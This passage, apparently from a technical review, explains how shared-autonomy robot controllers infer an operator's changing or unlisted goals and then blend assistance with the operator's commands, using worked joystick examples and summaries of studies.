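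The choice of clips also mattered. Baker and colleagues calculated how well each model explained the dot's movements, without using people's answers, and in every experiment the model that explained the movements best also matched people's answers best. People seem to have adjusted their assumptions to the behaviour they saw. For a controller, this is a reason to estimate ε from operators rather than from a general theory of human nature.

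A model that relies on goal switches alone can miss a planned stop, as the third experiment showed. When the dot passed through the same out-of-the-way square from several starting points, people inferred a planned stop and expected another. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a new change of mind, so it predicted more erratic behaviour. Similarly, an operator who always moves the cup before the plate is following one plan, which a controller can represent by making the switch from cup to plate much more likely than other switches.

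### Simpler ways to forget

Many designers limit the influence of old evidence without modelling a change of goal. The most direct method is a sliding window, which calculates the belief from only the last few inputs. With a window of five, the cup's log-odds over the plate cannot rise above 10. Each push at 90° then adds evidence for the plate and removes an old push at 0°, so the log-odds fall by 4 at a time and the plate leads after three pushes.

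Exponential forgetting fades old inputs gradually. The controller raises its previous belief to a power λ slightly below one before each update:

$$
b_t(g) \propto P(u_t \mid x_t, g)\; b_{t-1}(g)^{\lambda}
$$

This multiplies the old log-odds by λ. With λ = 0.8, a push from ten inputs ago keeps about a tenth of its weight, and the log-odds again stop growing near 10.

A cap simply forbids any goal's probability from exceeding a set value, such as 0.99, and gives the excess to the others. Here are all the methods for the cup and the plate after 20 pushes at 0°:

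| Method | Cup after one push at 90° | Pushes until the plate leads | Pushes until the plate reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | over 0.999 | 21 | 22 |
| Switch probability of 0.02 | 0.85 | 2 | 3 |
| Window of five inputs | 0.998 | 3 | 4 |
| Forgetting with λ = 0.8 | 0.997 | 4 | 5 |
| Cap at 0.99 | 0.93 | 3 | 4 |

The window seems to be the best compromise when the goals are as easy to distinguish as the cup and the plate, since it withstands a slip and follows a real change only one push later than the switch model. The cup and the bottle are harder to distinguish. An operator who wants the cup adds an average of only 0.41 per push to its log-odds over the bottle, so a window of five pushes averages no more than about 2, or odds of 8 to 1, however long the operator steers. Forgetting with λ = 0.8 has the same limit. Both methods discard evidence at a constant rate, whether or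 not anything suggests a change.

The switch model weakens a confident belief more than exponential forgetting does, and a tentative belief less. When the cup leads the plate by 3 to 1, the switch step with ε = 0.02 reduces the odds to 2.8 to 1, while exponential forgetting reduces them to 2.4 to 1. When the cup leads by 313 to 1, the switch step reduces the odds to 42 to 1, and exponential forgetting reduces them to 99 to 1. Strong confidence makes a controller slow to follow a new plan, so the switch model's pattern of forgetting seems more useful.

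A cap is the most selective method, because it does nothing until the belief reaches the limit. But with three or more goals, a cap on the leader isn't enough. After 20 pushes at 0°, the bottle is about two trillion times as likely as the plate, so almost all of the remaining 0.01 goes to the bottle. An operator who turns to the plate must still undo that difference, which takes 49 pushes. The controller therefore also needs a floor under every goal's probability, such as 0.005. It then behaves much like the switch model. However, the designer has to pick the floor by trial and error, whereas ε is a rate that the designer can estimate from recordings.

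### Mixing recent and older evidence

Another approach judges each input over two lengths of time. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* combines the direction of the operator's latest command with a comparison of the last six commands:

$$
P(u_t \mid x_t, g) \propto \exp\big(w\, S_6(g) + (1-w)\, S_1(g)\big)
$$

$S_1(g)$ is the cosine similarity between the operator's current direction and the direction the controller would take for goal $g$. $S_6(g)$ compares the operator's last six commands with the controller's last six actions for that goal, after a small neural network summarises each sequence. The weight $w$ sets the balance between the two scores. The paper states, without giving figures, that direction alone makes the inference too sensitive to noise, while the six-command comparison alone is smooth but slow to follow a new goal.

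Mixing the evidence doesn't shorten the belief's memory, because the system still multiplies each new likelihood into everything that came before and has no switch step. In the joystick example, the neural network can be replaced with a plain average over the last six pushes, with equal weight on both parts and β still at 2. After 20 pushes towards the cup, the plate then takes the lead at the 23rd push towards it, two later than with the fixed-goal update. The delay occurs because the average still includes older pushes towards the cup, which weaken the evidence from the first few towards the plate. A short memory in the likelihood can filter noise, but a separate mechanism has to limit the accumulated belief.

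The same paper tested assistance during changes of plan. Twelve people steered a robot arm to pick up one of three pieces of stationery. In some trials they kept one goal, in others they changed once, and in others they turned to a second object and then back to the first. An audio prompt to change played when the arm crossed an invisible line.

The researchers measured disagreement, the average difference in direction between the person's commands and the controller's. Ordinary shared autonomy did not noticeably reduce it compared with no assistance, and when people turned back to their first object, disagreement was higher with assistance than without. Disagreement fell significantly when added resistance and guidance forces let people feel what the controller had inferred. The goal inference was the same with and without these forces, so the improvement came from better communication and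 is little evidence of which memory follows a change best. People who switch on a signal also switch cleanly, whereas someone who is undecided may drift between two objects.

### Working out when the plan changed

The switch model gives the current probability of each goal. Bayesian change-point detection also estimates when the current plan began. The controller keeps a separate hypothesis for each possible starting point and, under each one, computes the probability of each goal using only the inputs since then. When a new input arrives, hypotheses that predicted it well gain probability. The controller then reserves a small share of the probability for the hypothesis that the operator has just changed plan. To get the overall probability of each goal, it averages across the hypotheses, weighting each by its probability.

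In the example with ε = 0.02, after a long run of pushes at 0° followed by three at 90°, the probability that the operator changed plan immediately before the first 90° push is about 70%. Most of the remaining probability is for a slightly earlier or later change, or for no change.

With a fixed list of goals and a constant chance of change, this method can give the same goal probabilities as the simpler switch model, so the extra computation is useful only if the controller needs to know when the current plan began. The controller may need that time to estimate something else from only the inputs made since then, such as where on the table the operator wants to put the cup down. The method can also let the chance of a change depend on how long the current plan has lasted. The computation grows with every input, so practical versions discard start times that have become very improbable.

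A detector can use less computation by looking for sudden changes without calculating which goal explains them. *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) treats abrupt jumps in operators' behaviour as signs that they have changed goal. The software found more jumps in tasks with several goals, but it also found about ten in tasks with only one. A controller that cleared its belief at every jump would therefore repeatedly discard good evidence from operators who had not changed goal. A jump is more useful as a reason to raise ε briefly, so that the next few inputs determine whether the estimated goal changes.

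### Tracking a goal that can be anywhere

The methods described so far all choose the goal from a list of objects. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning*, estimate a goal that can lie at any point in space, with a sliding window. They use inverse optimal control, assuming that a moving system minimises some cost function and inferring that function from the system's motion. The goal's position is one of the function's unknown parameters.

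At each moment, Zhou and colleagues' software goes back a fixed number of steps to an earlier observed position. From there it calculates the best route to the goal it currently estimates, and where the system should be by now on that route. It then adjusts the estimated goal, along with other unknowns such as the system's mass, to reduce the gap between that predicted position and the real one, and moves the window of steps forward by one. Zhou and colleagues describe the choice of window length as a balance between stability and adaptability, since a longer window filters out more noise but takes longer to discard the old goal.

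They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The error in the estimated goal jumped whenever the drone changed destination and then fell quickly. Without the window, the estimate never settled after a change, because observations from the earlier goal kept distorting it. Across 100 random cases for each interval between changes, the window consistently reduced the average error. When changes came quickly, both versions performed poorly because neither had time to learn one goal before the next replaced it.

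An update took about 60 milliseconds in simulation, well within the 150 milliseconds between steps. In a flight with a real drone, it took 92 of the 100 milliseconds available. That flight had a single goal and a no-fly zone, so the evidence on changing goals comes only from simulation. The estimate was still wrong at step 35 and reached the right area only around step 60, as the drone began its second turn.

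The drone followed an optimal route by design, but a person using a joystick won't. The method also learns from the motion, which in shared autonomy includes the controller's own adjustments. It produces a single best estimate of the goal instead of a probability for each object, so just after an operator turns from the cup to the plate, the estimate could fall between them, where the bottle stands, if the window includes pushes toward both. This matters less when the goal lies on a continuum, such as where to set the cup down, because nearby guesses are nearly as good as the right one.

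### Which past actions still count

After an operator switches from the cup to the plate, the earlier pushes are no longer useful, except that they moved the hand. In other tasks, work done for the old goal can serve the new one. A cook who gives up on a stew and makes a salad can still use the chopped vegetables, so a robot helper that discards all its earlier observations loses useful information about what the cook might make next.

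In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of shared cooking task as in their work on critical decision points, but let the person switch to another of the 30 recipes partway through. The robot had a bank of some, but not all, of the possible ways to make each dish.

The robot keeps several candidate sequences, each a selection of the person's past actions that might belong to the current dish. It adds each new action to all of them and checks whether each resulting sequence appears in any known way of making a dish. It infers that the person has changed dish only when none of the sequences fits. For example, if someone who seemed to be making a salad picks up chocolate, no known way of making a salad accounts for it.

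The robot then decides which earlier actions to keep. It ranks them by generality, or how often they appear across the different dishes. Starting with the full history, it removes the least general actions first and looks for sequences that could belong to the same dish as the latest action. If the operator switches from a smoothie to a parfait, the robot would presumably remove "turn on the blender" before "fetch the berries". It keeps three candidate sequences because the correct one is uncertain.

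In terms of the switch model, this assumes that people tend to switch to dishes that use what they have already prepared. That is plausible in a kitchen, where starting again takes a lot of extra work. The assumption would fail for a cook who abandons the vegetables and bakes a cake, although the cook's next few actions should correct the inference.

The robot also chooses its own actions to make the person's goal clearer. For each candidate sequence, it counts how many of the remaining dishes each possible action would serve, and it prefers to take the widely useful actions itself. Since nobody may repeat an action, the person is left with actions that fit only a few dishes and therefore reveal more about the goal.

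Ghose and colleagues tested the method three times on each of the 870 ordered pairs of different recipes from a set of 30. One simulated operator never changed goal, another changed once at a random point and made no mistakes, and a third changed once but had a 10% chance of a mistake at every step. Without mistakes, the combinations took 28.7 steps on average. The robot estimated the probability of each dish using a classifier trained on 300,000 sequences, which identified the right dish for 86.8% of held-out sequences.

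The study mainly compared the Yale method with Jain and Argall's filter. When the operator kept one goal, both methods made their last wrong guess around the middle of the task. When the operator changed goal, whether or not they also made mistakes, the Yale method identified the new dish sooner, stopped making wrong guesses earlier and wasted fewer steps. Two other methods that also choose actions to reveal the goal, but assume it is fixed, did worse than the Yale method after a change.

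These results support modelling the change of plan explicitly. They don't show that the benefit came from keeping the right past actions, because Jain and Argall's filter only observes the operator, while the Yale robot also acts to draw out the person's goal. The researchers did not report a test in which the Yale robot kept its memory but stopped steering the person towards informative steps, which would have separated the two effects.

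The simulated cooks also suited the method well, because they worked only from the 30 listed recipes and changed plans at most once per run. Their mistakes, made at a fixed rate of 10%, are a fairer challenge. A wrong ingredient looks just like the start of a new dish, and the method always keeps the latest action when it searches for sets of actions that fit. The robot needed two to five seconds to choose each action, which is acceptable when people take turns in a kitchen but far too slow for joystick control.

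The only participant in the test on a physical robot was one of the researchers, who began a berry smoothie and then changed to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt into the glass instead of the blender. With the Yale method, the parfait was soon among the three dishes ranked most likely, and the robot went on to fetch oatmeal. Jain and Argall's filter did not adjust to the change until the last step. In both runs, the participant made the same first moves, changed at the same moment and made no mistakes.

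## Choosing the candidate goals and noticing when the true one is missing

The simulated cooks who changed their minds always switched to another of the 30 recipes on the robot's list. Real operators also want things that nobody listed. Bayes' rule can't identify those goals, because it only moves probability between the candidates. The controller therefore needs a good list and some way of noticing when the operator's goal isn't on it.

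### Where the list comes from

A designer can write the list of candidate goals by hand, which works when the options are few and fixed, such as the buttons on a panel. Backman et al. (2023), in *From Novice to Skilled*, point out that several shared-autonomy systems for robot arms, including Javdani and colleagues', need someone to define every goal in advance. They add that a system that lists objects from a single image taken at the start needs a person to step in when the scene is cluttered, and misses objects that were hidden or that arrive later.

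*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds possible goals with a camera on the robot arm's hand, even if the objects move during the task. The system performed as well as a version given the possible goals in advance, and it required significantly less effort from the operator than steering without help.

An object detector can't supply every candidate goal, because the operator may want to do different things with the same object, such as grasp a cup, tip it or push it aside. They may also want to put the cup down on an empty patch of table, which no detector would report as an object. A language model can fill some of these gaps by proposing actions that make sense in the scene, as in Fu and colleagues' system.

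Some systems don't use a list of candidate goals. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), the operator names the target in words and the software finds it in the camera images. The software doesn't have to infer the goal, but the operator has to speak again after each change of mind. Jia and colleagues' model instead writes its own description of what the operator is doing. In principle it can output any goal, but it is still worse at unfamiliar ones. Its average similarity scores were about 0.72 when neither the action's description nor the mission's had appeared in training, compared with 0.90 when both had.

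A very long list is not a good solution either, because more candidates take more inputs to tell apart and make a missing goal harder to notice. If the list includes an object in each of the joystick's eight directions, every push fits one of them, even if the operator's goal is not on the list.

### How a missing goal produces false certainty

Suppose the operator wants a spoon at 180°, and the controller lists only the cup, the bottle and the plate. With β = 2, a push at 180° has a probability of 0.007 if the goal is the cup, 0.013 if it is the bottle and 0.055 if it is the plate. The plate explains the push poorly, but better than the other two goals do, so starting from equal priors, one push raises the plate's probability to 0.73 and a second to 0.93.

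If the operator had pushed in random directions, each push would have had a probability of 0.125. The controller is therefore 93% sure of a goal that predicts the inputs less than half as well as chance. The warning is in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the overall probability of the input under the list. For the first push it is only 0.025, but the controller divides by it and then discards it. (Systems that learn people's preferences can make the same mistake when none of the reward functions they consider is right.)

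*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) shows what can happen on a real robot arm when the true goal is missing. A user wanted to open a drawer, but the robot had information only about a notepad and a roll of tape. The drawer and notepad were both in front of the robot, so its help was useful at first. It then inferred with high confidence that the user wanted the notepad, which was next to the drawer. The user kept steering towards the drawer while the robot pulled towards the notepad, and neither could finish.

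### Adding a "none of these" hypothesis

The controller can keep the warning by adding one more hypothesis to the list, "none of these", under which every direction has a probability of 0.125. Suppose it gets a prior of 0.1 and the three objects get 0.3 each. If the operator pushes at 180°, the belief develops like this:

| Pushes at 180° | Plate, without the extra hypothesis | Plate, with it | "None of these" |
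|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The extra hypothesis does little harm when the list is complete. If the operator wants the cup and pushes at 0°, the probability of "none of these" falls to 0.06 after one push and 0.02 after two.

It works poorly when an unlisted object lies in nearly the same direction as a listed one. With the unlisted spoon at 135°, a push straight at it has a probability of 0.226 if the goal is the plate, nearly twice its probability if pushes are random. After three such pushes, the plate has a probability of 0.93 and "none of these" has fallen to 0.05.

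Random pushing is also a strange description of someone who wants a spoon. That person pushes consistently in one direction, which the controller just doesn't know yet. A better version of the hypothesis assumes an object in one of the eight directions, each equally likely:

$$
P(u_1,\dots,u_t \mid \text{unlisted}) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{\theta}\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(u_i \mid \theta)
$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction of the unlisted object, and $P(u_i \mid \theta)$ is the usual input model for an object in that direction. The first push is no more informative than before, because an object in an unknown direction makes every push equally likely. The second push is stronger evidence for an unlisted goal because it agrees with the first. For the spoon at 180°, the probability of an unlisted goal rises from 0.36 to 0.78 to 0.96. For the spoon at 135°, this probability overtakes the plate's at the sixth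 push, whereas in the random version it never would.

If the operator pushes straight at the plate, the probability of an unlisted goal settles at 0.04. This is the chance that the operator wants something directly behind the plate, which no push from this side can rule out.

### Inferring β as confidence in the model

The Boltzmann model predicts random pushing when β is 0, so "none of these" amounts to a suspicion that β is much lower than the designer assumed. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a general method that treats β as a measure of how well the model explains a person's current behaviour and estimates it in real time. A low value may mean that the person is careless, or that they are acting sensibly for a reason the model leaves out.

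The controller keeps a joint belief over β and the goal, and updates it with each action:

$$
b_t(\beta, g) \propto P(u_t \mid x_t;\, \beta, g)\; b_{t-1}(\beta, g)
$$

If β can only be 0 or 2, with a prior of 0.1 on 0, this gives the same 0.36, 0.62 and 0.80 for the spoon at 180°. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values, so a small mismatch could lower the estimate of β without bringing it to zero. Between observations, they also let the belief about β drift back towards equal probabilities. This works like the switch probability for goals, and lets confidence recover once the person's behaviour makes sense again.

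The researchers applied the method to a small quadcopter flying through a room where someone was walking. When β was low, the predicted positions of the person spread out, so the quadcopter avoided a larger area. The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated quadcopter. They compared the method with two that kept β fixed, one at 0.05, which hardly relies on its model, and one at 10, which relies on it almost completely.

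Inferring β did no harm when people walked straight to a known goal. When they walked round a coffee spill missing from the quadcopter's map, the quadcopter that inferred β kept further from them than either alternative did and still arrived sooner.

In the test of unlisted goals, people walked to two listed goals and then back to the start, which was not listed. All three methods kept similar distances from the person, so inferring β didn't make the quadcopter safer, but it did let it finish several seconds faster. The two fixed values of β were extremes, so the experiment doesn't establish how much better inference is than a sensible value in between. The walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the quadcopter.

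### How quickly confidence can fall

Bajcsy and colleagues calculated how long such a method needs to notice that its model is wrong. They simulated a pedestrian in a bookshop, with the door as the only modelled goal and β limited to 0 or 1. Even if the pedestrian moved in the most revealing way possible, reaching 90% confidence that β was 0 took between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds, or two to six observations. It took longer in a cramped corner, where every available movement was also a plausible way to the door, than in the open space near the door, where the pedestrian could walk away from it.

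A robot that started out confident in its model took longer still. Likewise, with the joystick, four pushes at 180° raise the probability of "none of these" to 0.90 if its prior is 0.1, but it takes seven if the prior is 0.01. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should stay more cautious around people in cramped places, because it will discover its mistake more slowly there.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) later made the method more practical for complicated predictors, applying it to a neural network that predicts how other drivers will steer and accelerate. When a driver takes an action to which the network gave a low probability, β falls and the range of predicted actions widens. In one example, another car made an unexpected U-turn, and the self-driving car detected the possible collision two seconds earlier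 than it would have without the confidence estimate and stopped in time.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, ran the joint belief over β and goals on a graphics processor. With five values of β and ten goals, the system could predict one person's movements about 125 times a second. They then had a wheeled robot drive among up to five people in a small room. At first the robot was too cautious because the predictions filled most of the free space. They fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone who was standing still. Some near misses still occurred, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people behaving differently from the model. Because the list of goals remained fixed, a low β could make the robot more careful without showing where anyone was going.

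### From low confidence to a new goal

In all of these systems, the machine predicts people in order to avoid them. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, brought the idea to an operator steering a robot arm. Their software estimates a separate β for each goal:

$$
\hat\beta_g = \frac{t\,k}{2\,(\lambda + E_g)}
$$

Here $E_g$ is the excess path cost for goal $g$ after $t$ time steps, $k$ is the number of dimensions in each robot action, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the estimate finite. Dividing the excess by elapsed time accounts for the waste that even a good operator accumulates. For example, a ten-centimetre detour is bad in the first second but normal after ten seconds.

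If the estimate for the most likely goal is 1 or less, the operator keeps full control. If the estimate for every goal is below a threshold, the software treats the true goal as missing from the list and requests demonstrations. It then learns a cost function for the new goal from the demonstrations and adds the goal to the list.

The researchers had the simulated arm follow an ideal path to an unlisted goal. The belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, while the confidence in every goal stayed low. A controller that based its assistance on the belief would have taken over completely and steered the arm to the wrong place.

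Eleven people then used a keyboard to steer the simulated arm to a listed goal, to an unlisted one, and through an unlisted pouring task. With the listed goal, the confidence method did about as well as ordinary assistance, and better than no assistance. With the unlisted tasks, it significantly reduced error and effort compared with ordinary assistance, which sometimes forced people to the wrong goal and prevented them from pouring. Before the robot had learned the new tasks, people did no better with the confidence method than with no assistance, because it mostly left the steering to them. After five demonstrations of each task, the method reduced their effort on both.

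### A list that changes during the task

Fu and colleagues try to find the missing goal before the operator has to demonstrate it. They infer the goal with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses (particles) and replaces the guesses as the situation changes. Each particle is a candidate goal. The operator's inputs change the weights, and a language model proposes new candidates while the operator steers.

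The language model receives a written description of the scene, including the objects and their positions, and a list of the goals the operator has already completed or rejected. It outputs an action and an object, such as "open the oven". The system queries the model many times in parallel and groups outputs that mean the same thing.

To decide how many answers are enough, it uses the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians developed for judging how much of a population a sample has covered:

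$$
\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}
$$

Here $n$ is the number of proposals so far, and $f_1$ is the number of goals proposed exactly once. If many goals have been proposed only once, there are probably others that haven't been proposed yet. The system stops when $\hat C$ reaches 0.95.

Suppose that after 40 proposals the language model has suggested the cup 18 times, the plate 12 times, the bottle 8 times, and two other goals once each. Coverage is then 1 − 2/40, or 0.95, and the system stops. It drops the two goals that came up once and normalizes the remaining counts to get a prior of 0.47 for the cup, 0.32 for the plate and 0.21 for the bottle. The rule also needs a minimum number of proposals, because otherwise it would stop after two if they happened to agree.

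Coverage here refers only to the goals the language model tends to propose. If the model never proposes the spoon, the estimate can reach 1 even though the spoon is missing. The rule also discards unusual proposals, which are the most likely to help an operator with an unusual goal. Similarly, the prior reflects how often the model suggests a goal, which may differ from how often this operator wants it.

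The system therefore scores each candidate by its cosine agreement with the operator's input averaged over one second. If every score is below 0, the system selects no goal and returns full control to the operator. It also includes the failure in its next request to the language model, so that the model can propose something different. The system caps every goal's probability at 0.95.

This rule is quick because it doesn't accumulate evidence, but it triggers only on inputs that point away from everything on the list. A push at 180° is exactly 90° from the plate, so its cosine with the plate is 0 and the rule would narrowly fail to trigger, though "none of these" would already be the leading hypothesis after two such pushes. If the controller lists three objects spaced evenly round the hand, every push is within 60° of one of them, so the rule can never trigger.

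### The 12-person study

Fu and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who used a joystick to do household tasks with a real robot arm in three scenes. Nobody gave the system a list of the tasks. For the first two scenes, it started with a library of relevant skills, which are short programs that carry out an action. For the third, it had none, so it had to write its own programs and improve them from the operator's corrections.

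The researchers compared the particle-filter system with plain teleoperation and two other systems, CASPER and SAPS. CASPER asks the operator to confirm a predicted action and then performs it alone. SAPS blends the operator's inputs with a pretrained robot policy, and participants told it their goal aloud. The particle-filter system helped only when a goal's probability was above 0.8, and its own action then made up only a tenth of the movement.

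In the first two scenes, people succeeded more often and finished sooner with the particle-filter system than with SAPS or CASPER. The system also predicted the goal more accurately than CASPER, which one participant said "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". In the third scene, people had to steer through the whole task on their first attempt, but by the third attempt all of them succeeded. The success rate with SAPS was about 67%.

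The particle-filter system had similar success rates and completion times to plain teleoperation, but people spent less of that time steering. For someone who finds a joystick tiring, that may matter more than finishing sooner. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the particle-filter system, and the other preferred plain teleoperation.

The study compared complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of a changing list. The particle-filter system also learned from corrections and was easy to override, and either could explain its popularity. The most informative comparison would have been with an otherwise identical system that used a fixed list. Practice may explain some of the improvement in the third scene, where people repeated the tasks three times with this system. The researchers also put markers on the objects so that the software could identify them reliably, which excluded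 missed objects, an obvious way for a goal to be left off the list.

### Telling noise, a new plan and an unlisted goal apart

When the inputs stop fitting the leading goal, the operator may have slipped, may have switched to another listed goal, or may want something unlisted. Confidence alone can't distinguish these cases. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator with a listed goal could look like someone with an unlisted one. In the joystick example, an operator who always pushes at 180° and one who pushes at random both have an average cosine of 0 with the plate, so the best-fitting β for the plate is 0 for both, even though the first operator is perfectly consistent.

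What separates them is whether the surprising inputs agree with each other. Suppose the controller is sure that the operator wants the cup, then sees a push it didn't expect. It allows a 2% chance that something changed just before that push, and divides this equally between the bottle, the plate, an unlisted object in an unknown direction, and random pushing. Counting both random pushing and slips on the way to the cup as noise, the next four pushes lead to these probabilities:

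| Next four pushes | Noise | New plan, listed goal | Unlisted goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90°, 0°, 0°, 0° | over 0.99 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 90°, 90°, 90°, 90° | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 180°, 180°, 180°, 180° | 0.06 | under 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 180°, 315°, 90°, 225° | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A return to the old direction indicates a slip. Steady pushes towards a listed object indicate a new plan, and steady pushes in a direction with no listed object indicate an unlisted goal. Scattered pushes indicate noise. After one push at 180°, the cup would still have a probability of about 0.82, so the controller has to wait for at least one or two more pushes before it can tell which case applies.

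A detour can look like an unlisted goal. An operator who wants the cup but has to steer round a jug that the camera missed will push steadily in the wrong direction for a while. The coffee spill in Fisac and colleagues' work lowered β for the same reason. The inputs after the hand has cleared the jug help distinguish the two cases. If the operator then steers back towards the cup, the list already included the true goal, and the error was the jug missing from the map.

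The hardest case is an unlisted object directly behind a listed one. In the second row of the table, most of the 0.11 for an unlisted goal belongs to an object behind the plate, and more pushes at 90° will leave the odds between the two at 8 to 1 in favour of the plate until the hand reaches it. If the operator then closes the gripper, the goal was the plate. Once the hand has passed the plate, the plate lies at 270°, and another push at 90° is 55 times as probable if the goal is the object beyond it. A single such push changes the odds from 8 to 1 for the plate to about 7 to 1 against it.

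## Helping while the goal is still uncertain

After one push at 0°, the cup has a probability of 0.59, the bottle 0.33 and the plate 0.08. The controller could wait for more pushes, start moving the arm, or ask the operator. According to the review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), too little help leaves the operator with a high workload, and too much can erode their sense of control.

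### Waiting for a confident guess

The simplest approach is to give no help until one goal's probability passes a threshold, then help as if that goal were certain. Javdani and colleagues call this predict-then-act. With a threshold of 0.9, the joystick controller would start to help after only four pushes at 0°.

The wait before a controller starts helping can be much longer on a real arm. In one feeding study, the controller took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold for helping, and it helped for only 31% of the time. By then, participants had already done the tedious part, turning the fork to point at the plate. One said that "most of the hard work was done by me."

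That controller based its confidence on the fork's distance from a bite rather than on a Bayesian belief. Its confidence was zero until the fork came within a set distance, then rose as the fork got closer. A controller that used the Bayesian probabilities might have started helping sooner, though perhaps not by much, since turning the fork reveals little about the goal.

Lowering the threshold makes the help start earlier but also makes it wrong more often. A designer can instead phase the help in gradually. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the controller has no extra authority below the threshold, and above it the authority grows with confidence and with closeness to the goal.

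### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many kinds of assistance fit one formula:

$$
(1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\,a
$$

Here $u$ is the operator's command, $a$ is what the controller would do for the goal it estimates is most likely, and $\alpha$ is the controller's share, between 0 and 1. In a sudden takeover, $\alpha$ jumps from 0 to 1. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed making $\alpha$ depend on confidence, which can be measured by the probability of the most likely goal or by how close that goal is.

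They also tested how quickly $\alpha$ should rise. Eight students moved their own arms to steer a robot arm towards one of two objects. In the timid version, $\alpha$ rose gradually and stopped short of full control. In the aggressive version, the controller took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers made the prediction right in half of the tasks and wrong at first in the other half.

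Wrong predictions added an average of 30.1 seconds to a task, compared with 22.9 seconds for a hard-to-reach object. The aggressive version was faster for every participant when the task was hard and the prediction was right, but it did badly when the prediction was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive version would save time overall if fewer than 16% of predictions were wrong. This estimate is rough because the study had so few participants, and it is based only on time. Some participants preferred the timid version on easy tasks, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

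Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that $\alpha$ should depend on the user and on the robot's confidence in itself, as well as on confidence in the goal. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) does part of this by combining confidence in the inferred goal with a running estimate of how reliably the robot's own neural network can carry out the action. This estimate matters because a controller can identify a cup as the goal with high confidence and still be bad at grasping cups.

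### When two safe commands make an unsafe one

Suppose the jug again stands between the hand and the cup. The operator pushes at 45° to pass it on one side, while the controller's planner outputs 315° to pass it on the other. Either route is safe, but with $\alpha$ = 0.5 the sideways components cancel and the arm heads at 0°, straight into the jug.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, makes this objection to blending in general. If the controller's share is small in such a case, the operator gets no real help. If it is large, the controller overrides a safe choice. Any share in between risks a collision. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when a blend will fail like this.

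Trautman's alternative keeps several possible routes, each with a probability, and looks for the one that best combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. For the jug, that would be a route on the operator's side. He shows that blending is the special case with only one possible route each for the operator and the controller. The mathematics is a good reason to distrust blending among obstacles, but he reports no experiments. He also grants that blending works well when the two preferred routes are close together. On an open table, they usually would be. A designer could also check the blended command for collisions before the arm carries it out, although the arm might then stop in front of the jug.

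He also objects that a controller which infers the goal from the operator's inputs and then blends in those same inputs uses the data twice. This seems less serious, because the operator's command is an instruction as well as evidence of the goal, and a designer may want the arm to follow it directly whatever goal the controller infers.

### Minimising the expected cost

Predict-then-act and ordinary blending both pick one goal to help with. Javdani and colleagues' main idea was that some movements help with several goals, so the controller doesn't have to pick one.

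They model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the goal. If $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the controller's movements from everything it has observed, the best achievable expected cost is

$$
J^*(x,b) = \min_{\pi} \sum_g b(g)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{total cost of } \pi \mid x, g\big]
$$

Finding the best $\pi$ for a robot arm is generally infeasible, because the calculation has to cover every belief the controller might hold later. Hindsight optimisation avoids this by swapping the minimum and the sum:

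$$
J^{\mathrm{HS}}(x,b) = \sum_g b(g)\, \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{total cost of } \pi \mid x, g\big] = \sum_g b(g)\, J_g(x)
$$

$J_g(x)$ is the lowest expected cost of finishing from state $x$ when the goal is known to be $g$. Making the swap means assuming that the operator's goal will become known right after the next movement. The resulting estimate is optimistic, and $J^{\mathrm{HS}}$ is never higher than $J^*$, because a controller that knows the goal can use the best plan for that goal, whereas one that doesn't needs a single plan that copes with all the possible goals.

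The controller then chooses the movement

$$
a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g b(g)\, C_g(x,u,a)
$$

where $C_g(x,u,a)$ is the cost of moving by $a$ now, on top of the operator's input $u$, and then finishing in the best way for goal $g$. Each $C_g$ is an ordinary planning problem with a known goal.

For the cup, the bottle and the plate, let the cost be the distance still to travel. A short step of length $d$ at angle $\varphi$ brings the hand closer to an object at angle $\theta_g$ by $d\cos(\varphi-\theta_g)$. The expected saving is therefore

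$$
d \sum_g b(g)\cos(\varphi-\theta_g)
$$

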